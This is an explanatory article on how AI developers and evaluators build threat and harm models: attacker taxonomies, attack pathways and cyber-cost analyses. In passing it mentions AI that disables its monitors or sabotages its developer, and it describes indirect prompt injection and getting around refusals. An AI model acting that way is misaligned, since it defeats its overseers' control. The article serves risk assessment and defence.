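# Harm models and threat models in AI safety policy

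## What harm models and threat models are

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system, with which resources and by which route. A harm model is a structured account of the kind, causes, severity, scale and duration of the damage that could result, and of its victims. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments use both to decide what to test a system for, how much dangerous ability is too much, which uses to forbid and which protections to require. Threat modelling is older than the AI debate and comes from computer security and national security.

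A threat model and a harm model can fit together in one sentence. In August 2023, while the US Congress was looking at ways to protect people from AI, the security specialist Daniel Miessler (2023) used *ATHI* to propose a template for policymakers with four slots: actor, technique, harm and impact. In his view, anyone who finds AI frightening should be able to say who would do something harmful, how they would do it, what would happen as a result, and what effects that would have. In an invented example, a criminal gang with little technical skill (actor) uses a language model to write and adapt ransomware (technique), which locks a hospital's records (harm), so that the hospital cancels operations and some patients die (impact).

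Miessler kept the template to one sentence because people think in stories. He feared that without a structure like this, legislators would pass laws that missed the problem or caused new harms. The first two slots form a brief threat model, and the last two form a harm model. The template has no slot for how likely the attack is or for what the gang could have done without the language model. Much of the work on AI risk since then has addressed those two questions.

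### Capability, threat, harm and risk

Public debate often uses "capability", "threat", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. In the hospital case, the capability is the model's ability to write working ransomware, which it has even if nobody asks for any. The threat is the gang, with its motive, skills and access to the hospital's network. The harm is the cancelled operations and the deaths. Risk covers all three, plus how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

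Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes a similar set of terms from risk-management standards, which define a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually expressed through sources, events, consequences and likelihood. Chin classes a model's dangerous capabilities as hazards, since the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapons project. His pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons starts with the hazard, a model with the relevant capabilities. The event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

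A harm model can also exist without an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view of four areas of risk. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, have no adversary. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An analyst could write a full harm model of the resulting blackout, including its length and its victims, even though there is no threat actor.

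### How the main documents use the terms

Chin notes that "risk modelling" has no universally accepted definition. In finance it usually means a mathematical representation with probability distributions, while writers on AI mostly mean a step-by-step account of how a risk turns into a harm, with or without numbers. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling" because the latter already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin agrees with the choice because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none.

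AI companies have mostly kept the older term. Besides the Google DeepMind paper, three documents show the range of its meanings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* set out those companies' rules for catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveys common practice in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

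| Source | "Threat model" or "threat modelling" | "Threat scenario" or nearest term | Does it need a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Finding plausible ways for threat actors to cause severe harm, with the expected damages | Pathway to harm | Yes, for misuse |
| Anthropic | The specific ways in which models might pose threats; elsewhere, a synonym for catastrophic risks | Threat pathway | No: sabotage by a misaligned AI counts |
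| Meta | An exercise that starts from a catastrophic outcome and looks for routes to it | One causal pathway that may be sufficient for the outcome | No: an AI that disables its monitors counts |
| Frontier Model Forum | A process for anticipating how threat actors might use frontier AI, and mapping the routes | An account of how adversaries reach a severe outcome, with the tasks, model capabilities and other tools involved | Yes by definition, though the survey also covers autonomous AI behaviour |

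Outside assessors have tended to use the term "risk model". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' threat modelling as risk modelling, and asks for more published detail on causal pathways so that experts can check them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is stricter, requiring a risk model to break a scenario into measurable steps and give a numerical estimate for each. It argues that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong, so the modeller learns little from it.

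Most of this disagreement is about words, but two parts have consequences. Shah and colleagues include expected damages in the threat model, which makes it harder for a reader to see which judgements about damage a given limit is based on. An organisation that takes "threat" to require an attacker may never model the power-grid case.

From here on, a "threat model" describes the actor and the route, and a "harm model" describes the damage. A "risk model" combines the two and adds estimates of likelihood and severity, in words or numbers. A "threat scenario" is a specific combination of actor, route and outcome. The actor is normally a person, a group or a state, but it can also be an AI system that acts against its developer's intent.

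### Where the method came from

Threat modelling took its familiar form from two software security techniques of the late 1990s. At Microsoft, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below, which help an analyst find the cheapest attack. Designers use both techniques to work out how their product could be attacked before someone attacks it.

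An AI system can be the means of an attack as well as its target. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) separate attacks with an "effect on model", such as tampering with a system's training, from attacks with an "effect on world", in which someone uses a model against other people. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, already covered some of the first kind. Ee and colleagues called for a similar catalogue of the second kind, based on real incidents and research on what is possible, and suggested limiting public access to it so that it would not help attackers. The hospital sentence and most of the scenarios that drive AI safety policy describe effects on the world. The main limitation of the approach, which Ee and colleagues also list, is that it considers only adversaries.

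National security and other high-risk fields contributed the practice of handling extreme risks separately. The Frontier Model Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Biosecurity specialists became involved through workshops with AI researchers. Developers use these workshops, along with methods such as tabletop exercises and expert surveys, to work out how a model might contribute to a weapon. This mix of expertise differs from that in aviation, where risk management deals mainly with unintended failure.

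The first frontier safety frameworks combined these strands in late 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework the same year, and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels, set required protections for each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. By June 2025, more than a dozen companies had published frameworks.

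### From threat model to safeguard

The documents differ in detail, but the work they describe runs roughly as follows.

1. Describe the actor, the route and the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) has analysts first fix their assumptions about tools, skills and resources, for actors from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups (well-resourced hacking teams, often with a state behind them). They then work back from the worst outcomes, with past cases such as the NotPetya attack as a guide. Analysts can also begin from what a model can do and ask who might exploit it, and the Forum's earlier survey recommends combining the two.

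2. Estimate what the AI adds. The baseline is what the actor could do without the AI system in question, and uplift is the improvement in the actor's performance that comes from access to it. If the gang can already rent ransomware from other criminals, its baseline is high and the uplift may be small.

3. Test the model. Nobody can attack a real hospital to see whether the model helps, so evaluators use stand-ins. Shah and colleagues list multiple-choice questions, open questions that a human marks, practical tasks for an AI agent, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. Evaluators also have to put real effort into drawing out the most a model can do, because a determined attacker will.

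4. Set a threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Many frameworks pair it with a second test, which asks whether the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place is low enough to go ahead.

5. Choose safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a model's refusals, classifiers that screen conversations, limits on access, or account bans. The route in the threat model shows where to put them. Refusals may stop the gang at the chat window, but they do little once the gang has a copy of the model's parameters, since anyone with a copy can train the refusals away.

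6. Revise. Meta promises to review its framework at least once a year. Anthropic's changelog runs to nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

In practice, the steps don't always follow this order. Shah and colleagues, for instance, derive the threshold from the threat model, then design tests to detect when a model is getting close to it. Their sample threshold is met when a model can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can write a test for that, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count, which Shah and colleagues say takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

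### Why a capability score does not settle policy

Regulating by test score without considering the actors fails because the same capability can contribute to different threats. Meta's framework lists doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialty as an enabling capability for three outcomes: small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors making known weapons of medium impact, a well-resourced and highly skilled group producing a high-impact agent, and a group with extensive resources speeding up work on a novel agent. Passing a doctoral-level exam is relevant to all three, but a model's score doesn't show which has become more likely. The other abilities on Meta's list distinguish the outcomes better. The small cells also need technical material explained in terms a non-expert can follow, whereas the group working on a novel agent needs help designing and running workflows with specialised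 biological software.

Anthropic defines its thresholds partly by the actor. One covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain existing chemical or biological weapons. Another covers help to well-resourced teams developing new ones, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses this second threshold if it can substitute for a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share. The recommended protections are stronger for better-resourced actors. Those for the first threshold have to hold against individuals and small teams, and those for the second against well-staffed groups that might steal the model outright. Anthropic explicitly includes users backed by a top-tier state only in its recommendations for a further threshold,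 which covers AI that can automate the work of large research teams.

The choice of safeguards depends on who the attackers are and how much damage they do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 unskilled gangs try to attack a hospital each year and one succeeds, while 20 professional crews try and ten succeed. If they all get the same model, and it raises the amateurs' success rate to one in 100 and the professionals' to 55 per cent, the amateurs succeed ten times and the professionals eleven. The model has added nine amateur attacks and one professional attack. It adds none by a state intelligence service that could already get into any hospital it chose, though the service may get in faster. On these figures the sensible policy is to make casual misuse difficult. But if each amateur attack shuts down one clinic and each professional attack shuts down a chain of fifty hospitals, the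 one extra professional attack does more damage than the nine amateur ones together. The priority then shifts to safeguards that can withstand skilled attackers, even though the model's test score is the same.

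## Describing who might misuse the system

The hospital example described the gangs and professional crews by little more than their success rates. To test a model against such a gang, an evaluator needs to know how many people are in it, what they already know, how much they can spend and how long they will keep trying. The word "unskilled" doesn't specify any of these. One team could recruit first-year students for an afternoon, another could hire junior programmers for a month, and both could report that they had tested for low-skilled attackers.

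### How developers describe attackers

Twelve AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks by 21 April 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) extracts every description of an attacker from their passages on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The paper is a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University, which is a reason to be careful with its proposals, but anyone can check its survey against the published frameworks.

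Magic, a start-up that works on AI for programming, gave the most concrete description. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and who, given three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator can build a test from this description because it specifies whom to recruit, how much computing to allow and when to stop.

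Most of the other policies give evaluators less detail about the actor. Microsoft's cyber thresholds refer to a "low-skilled actor" and "a well-resourced and expert actor" without defining either, although its CBRN thresholds equate an expert with someone who has a PhD in a related field. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in either area, and Anthropic describes several for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. The survey covers the policies at one point in time, and Anthropic, for example, had revised its policy again by July.

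The vagueness matters because several of these developers also promise realistic tests. OpenAI aims to match the upper end of the effort attackers would put into drawing out a model's abilities, and Microsoft wants its testers' resources to reflect those of real actors. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise without knowing which actor the developer means. For instance, a tester has to decide whether to give the model five attempts at a task or a hundred, and that depends on the attacker's resources.

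He also points out that DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, have published very little about the attackers they worry about, even though they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### Existing ways to classify attackers

Cybersecurity already has a standard language for describing attackers, called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which organisations use to share intelligence about cyber threats. It is maintained by the standards body OASIS. Analysts can classify a threat actor using twelve types, such as criminal, hacker or terrorist, and seven roles, such as malware author or sponsor. The *Threat Actor Sophistication* scale has seven levels of skill, from "none" for a complete novice to "strategic" for an attacker who can plant vulnerabilities in supply chains. A separate scale, *Attack Resource Level*, runs from an individual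 to a government and draws on a library of attacker types that Intel published in 2007. Skill and resources are rated separately because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no money, and an unskilled one may have the backing of an organised crime ring.

RAND, the American research organisation, took the opposite approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), combining skill, staff, money, time and access into one five-tier scale of "operational capacity" (OC). It used the scale to examine how well AI companies would have to protect their models' parameters against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of research know-how.

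| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
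| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

The tiers grade operations, so one organisation can appear in several tiers. When a capable group of hackers attacks targets indiscriminately, that is an OC2 operation. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Each tier includes, by definition, all the capabilities of the tiers below it.

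A single scale works for a company choosing security measures, because measures that stop a crime syndicate should also stop a hobbyist. It works less well for describing misuse. Magic's attacker has the time and money of OC3 but the skill of an undergraduate, and no level on the scale matches that combination. OC3 also groups a disgruntled researcher with a syndicate of ten hackers because defending against either costs about the same, even though a helpful AI model would do very different things for them. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies and tells readers to adapt it where an operation doesn't fit.

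STIX has a different limitation, which is that analysts mostly fill in its threat actor entry after an attack, because OASIS defined the entry in an earlier version of the standard as covering "presumed intent and historically observed behavior". MITRE ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of hackers' techniques, also draws on real incidents. Such records help a company recognise a known group when it comes back, but they contain little about somebody who has never attacked anyone and might do so once a new model comes out.

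*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where a forecaster can look up how often attackers succeed at a given step. Deliberate biological attacks are few, and they differ widely in who carried them out, with which agent and by what means. The forecaster therefore has to ask experts how likely a hypothetical actor would be to succeed at a step such as formulating the agent, and the experts need a stated profile of that actor to give an estimate.

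Even in cybersecurity, records of the most capable attackers are sparse. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes describing attackers by what they have before they act. His taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and a profile consists of one tier (or a range of tiers) for each attribute.

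| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S1–S5) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces; runs their own copy; builds tools and workflows around it; alters its parameters; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | None; knows concepts and can follow protocols; has some specific expertise and can plan; executes and troubleshoots alone; has intuitive mastery |
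| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One to four people who do everything; about 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources; restricted or institutional access; self-controlled facilities; large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000; $1,000–$50,000; $50,000–$1 million; $1 million–$10 million; over $10 million |
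| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

The tiers come from both theory and data. For technical sophistication, Zhang adapted the STIX skill levels to AI and checked them against university and online courses. The organisational tiers are based mainly on Joshua Kilberg's study of terrorist groups, which applied his typology to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. The infrastructure tiers are based on a distinction from intrusion analysis between equipment attackers own and equipment they use but somebody else controls.

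To set the money bands, Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent. His main source covers forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, near the top of the middle band, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. He calls the highest band preliminary because few operations that expensive have left usable records.

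The time bands have a weaker basis. One source is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5 per cent of those 272 involved less than a day of planning, and 98 per cent ended within three years. The other source is the security company Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay in a network before someone notices them; the median was fourteen days in 2025. Planning an attack and hiding inside a network are different activities, and Zhang treats both sets of figures only as proxies. He added the two shortest bands partly because AI might shorten the work.

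### What novices lack

The knowledge tiers depend on a distinction between knowledge that people can write down and tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing the work. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three forms: weak, which people could often spell out but haven't; somatic, which lies in trained hands and senses; and communal, which a group of practitioners shares. A beginner may be unable to follow an instruction to stop when a culture looks right, for example, because they have never seen one that does.

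Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work Zhang uses, found that tacit knowledge was a binding constraint on weapons programmes. She distinguishes between novices, who have a general education; sub-experts, who know the theory of their discipline well but have never developed a weapon; and experts, who have both the theory and the practice. Textbooks and a good language model can teach a novice much of the theory a sub-expert knows, but it is much less clear that they can turn a sub-expert into an expert.

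Evaluators have tried to measure some of this with written questions. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the strongest models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Those scores cover only the know-how that specialists managed to put into questions, so they don't show that a novice with the model could do the lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for lone actors, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but are still limited by their expertise and by the difficulty of the physical work. It recommends measuring physical execution and recovery from failure separately from acquiring information.

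### Two profiles

The first of Zhang's two profiles describes a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone over several months. The researcher has access to a shared university laboratory, little money and little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. Zhang codes this profile as S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. Because the researcher already knows the science, testing whether the model can answer biology questions would not be useful. Zhang suggests testing whether it helps with planning and logistics, with PhD students or postdoctoral researchers as participants instead of second-year undergraduates.

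The other profile is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They can buy hacking tools, rent infrastructure and spend a moderate amount, but they know little about their targets (S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2). The model's factual knowledge matters a great deal for this group, because they could use it to research a target and understand its vulnerabilities. A suitable test would run over several sessions and check whether the model speeds up that research and lowers the skill the attack requires. A developer that called both the researcher and this group "moderately capable" could easily run the wrong test for each.

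The codes don't quite fit Zhang's own definitions, however. Somebody who has used only consumer chatbots belongs in S1, since S2 requires running one's own copy of a model. Rented infrastructure belongs in I2, since I3 requires control of it. The difference between S1 and S2 is important for an open-weight release because an S2 attacker can run a downloaded copy outside the developer's monitoring, while an S1 attacker would need help to do so. If Zhang places his own examples a tier too high, two companies would probably disagree about harder cases. He assessed the taxonomy himself against a published checklist and reports no trial in which separate analysts coded the same actor.

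### Whether the field needs a shared taxonomy

Zhang mainly argues that a shared taxonomy of attackers would make companies' test results easier to compare. Suppose one company finds that its model gives little help with a biological task, and another finds that its model gives a lot. If the first tested postdoctoral researchers and the second tested undergraduates, the results may reflect the participants more than the models. A shared taxonomy would make that difference visible, though companies could still worry about different attackers. Zhang wants developers to publish six-attribute profiles in their frameworks and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An outside body would audit this and keep a public register, much as economists register trials before they know the results.

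Others have independently concluded, more modestly, that evaluators should specify the actor they have in mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives sample wording for a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for separate results for different user groups and levels of expertise. Neither recommendation depends on these six attributes or on Zhang's boundaries between tiers.

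The claim that results for different actors cannot be compared is too strong. If a lone novice with $500 can complete a task with a model's help, a group that has everything the novice has and more presumably can too, although the group might have managed without the model. The inference fails when each actor is stronger in some respects. The graduate researcher has more knowledge and time than the criminals, but the criminals have more money, people and infrastructure, so evaluators can infer little about one from a result for the other. The matrix allows 12,500 profiles, and in most pairs each actor will have some advantage over the other. Evaluators can test only a few profiles, so they would still have to agree on which ones matter.

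Assuming the same actor would not be enough to make results comparable either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing written benchmarks, computer-based analyses and laboratory studies, because they measure different things whoever the actor is. Zhang's own analogy also suggests this. He cites a study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct, whose ratings correlate at between 0.38 and 0.71. The agencies' choice of different attributes accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence, and other causes accounted for the rest.

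The tiers can also look more precise than the evidence supports. Attackers with $60,000 and $900,000 fall in the same financial band, while those with $49,000 and $51,000 fall in different ones. Zhang says that a tier on one attribute does not constrain the tiers on the others, but he also says that money buys equipment and staff and that time lets people learn. A patient attacker who starts at P2 may be at P3 by the time of the attack. Because a profile describes an actor's starting position, an evaluator also needs to know what capabilities the actor could gain from there.

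This problem is worse when attackers can buy skills they lack. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which commercial, criminal and open sources all supply sophisticated tools. Google describes cybercrime as collaboration between separate groups. When police shut one down, others offering the same service soon replace it. The five criminals may know little about breaking into hospitals, but they can pay someone who knows more. Zhang's financial attribute covers such purchases in principle, but an evaluator who recruits five people with the same knowledge as the criminals will underestimate the group unless the recruits can also hire help.

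The matrix leaves out motive. It appears in the prose of both profiles, as ideology and as greed, but the codes record only capacity. A peaceful microbiologist with the same training, savings and patience as the radicalised researcher would get the same code. STIX handles this better, since OASIS gave attack motivation its own vocabulary alongside skill and resources. Motive affects which targets an attacker chooses and whether the threat of prison deters them. It also affects how many people with a given set of capacities would try an attack, and an analyst needs an estimate of that number to say how likely the harm is.

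A developer can get much of the benefit by using ordinary words instead of codes. The sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a degree, a sum of money, a type of pathogen and the step at which the group is expected to struggle. Another analyst can sort those facts into their own tiers, but couldn't recover $15,000 from "F2". One more sentence could add the group's motive, the time it has and the help it could buy.

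## Describing how misuse leads to harm, stage by stage

An actor profile describes what attackers have before they begin. To judge whether an AI system would help them, an analyst also needs a pathway, which sets out, in order, the stages they must complete to cause the harm and where they usually fail.

Invoice fraud is a convenient example because its stages are few and familiar. Suppose three people want to trick a company into paying an invoice for goods that nobody delivered. They have no contacts inside the company and no way into its computers, and for now they don't use AI.

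### Working back from the outcome

The analyst starts with the outcome, that the group has money it can spend, and works backward. The group must have moved the money out of the receiving account before the bank froze it. Before that, someone at the company must have approved the payment. Earlier, an employee must have believed the message asking for it, and before that the group must have found a company worth writing to. That gives four stages: find a target, write a convincing message, get the payment approved and move the money.

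The group must complete all four stages, so failure at any of them ends the attempt. But there may be more than one way to complete a stage. For instance, the group could pose as a supplier or as the company's finance director. Attack trees, the diagrams that Schneier popularised, show at each branching point whether the attacker needs every branch or just one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which applies attack trees to systems built on language models, labels the first case AND and the second OR. It also attaches defences to the steps they obstruct, so a rule that staff must phone a supplier before paying into a new account would appear next to the approval stage.

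*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds a third label, CHOICE, for cases where any of the alternatives would be enough but the attacker can try only one. If a failed message would put the whole finance department on guard, the group has to choose between the supplier and the finance director. Its chance of success is then the chance that the chosen option works, whereas under OR every extra alternative improves its chances.

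Safety engineers have long worked in a similar way. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and traces back the combinations of component failures and human errors that could cause it. Event tree analysis works forwards from an initial fault, following what happens if each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both techniques to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines the two directions, because reasoning forwards can reveal routes that nobody has used yet, and reasoning backwards from real harms keeps the analysis tied to things that happen.

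### Multiplying the stages

When an attacker must complete every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \dots$$

Here $s_1$ means success at the first stage, and the vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to attempts that have got through all the earlier stages. With invented figures for the invoice fraud, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or one success in fifty attempts.

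| Stage | Chance of success, given the earlier stages | Attempts still going, out of 100 | Overall chance if this stage never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | 0.8 | 80 | 0.025 |
| Write a convincing message | 0.5 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Get the payment approved | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Move the money | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |

Approval is the bottleneck, the stage where help can change the outcome most, because nine in ten of the attempts that reach it fail there, a higher share than at any other stage. Raising the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the group's overall chance of success, from 0.02 to 0.06, while a perfect message would at most double it, to 0.04. If the group perfected every stage except approval, it would still succeed only one time in ten.

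An evaluator who tested only whether a model writes good emails would therefore be testing a stage where even the best help could make little difference. Help could make more difference at the approval stage, but approval depends largely on the company's own procedures, and a model may have little to offer against a firm that always phones its suppliers. The evaluator still has to test how much the model helps at the stage the calculation identifies.

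Murray and colleagues use this formula in nine cyber scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes set the probability of success at preparatory stages to 100 per cent, because a group that never finishes preparing never launches an attack; they count such failures as fewer attempts instead. An analyst could treat the search for a target the same way, as long as the 0.8 didn't also reflect the failures. The method simplifies attacks by treating each stage as either a success or a failure and leaving out optional steps that improve the odds.

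### Stages from cybersecurity

Analysts of computer attacks can usually use an existing list of stages. The defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The name comes from the idea that a defender who blocks any one stage stops the whole attack.

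Real attackers, however, skip stages and go back to earlier ones, and Ee and colleagues consider the Kill Chain too idealised for designing defences. They prefer MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (the attacker's immediate goals, such as getting in or avoiding detection) and techniques (how the attacker pursues them). In 2023 it had 14 tactics and more than 300 techniques. The tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker may use one several times or not at all. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 companies in which 81 per cent used ATT&CK, but only 57 per cent found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools.

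Murray and colleagues also chose ATT&CK's tactics, after considering detailed attack trees of a typical company network. They decided against the trees because no single network could represent all the others, data on particular set-ups were sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Even with the broader tactics, each expert had to make 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario, each with a range and a written reason. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) draws on both the Kill Chain and ATT&CK, and assesses what AI adds to existing attacks at each of seven steps.

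MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adopts ATT&CK's tactics, but Ee and colleagues find the fit awkward. A spy may spend months working deeper into a network, while someone attacking a chatbot may only need to type a cleverly worded prompt into its public interface. In August 2023, most of the techniques ATLAS listed under "impact" concerned damage to the model itself, and only one covered misuse against outsiders.

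*MATRA* (2026), a method for mapping attacks on AI agents, lays out an attack as a tree with the harmful impact at the root. The levels below are the attacker's objectives, then general techniques from public catalogues, and then the specific ways into the system. One technique is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the AI will read. An email to customer support is one way into the system for this technique.

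An attack on a model can also be one stage of an attack that uses the model against someone else. If a chatbot refuses to write the fraudulent message, the group has to get around the refusal first, and this extra stage can fail. The group can still write the message without help, so the refusal limits only what the AI adds.

### Where AI would make attacks cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used the Kill Chain to find the stages at which AI would change attacks most. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be expensive. For example, finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software can take an expert months, which has limited some attacks to well-funded groups. They propose tracking attackers' costs with a regularly updated "basket" of typical attacks,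 much as statisticians track inflation.

To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant. They picked seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. Some of the people recorded had tried to use AI to write more persuasive messages for "business email compromise", the security industry's name for frauds like the one in the invoice example.

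Records of this kind show what attackers ask AI to do, but not how much each stage of an attack costs. To estimate this, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and chose 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses that every stage would require from a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. A second expert estimated or reviewed each case. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

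| Kill Chain stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools for the attack | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain access | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
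| Command and control | Sets up a channel for giving orders | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

Preparing the tools accounted for more than a third of the average cost, and studying the target for almost a fifth. The last stage's share depends heavily on the SolarWinds attack, and falls to 11 per cent when that attack is excluded.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 hacking exercises that require the skills needed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at operational security (avoiding detection and identification) and in about 6 per cent at exploiting vulnerabilities. Those scores are long out of date, but the contrast was useful to evaluators, who had focused mostly on exploiting vulnerabilities and seldom tested evasion, where the model showed more promise.

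The cost estimates are rough. They come from ten employees of one company and describe what the work would cost a well-paid specialist, which may be very different from what it costs a criminal gang. All 13 attacks also succeeded, so the estimates show where a successful attack takes effort but not where other attackers gave up.

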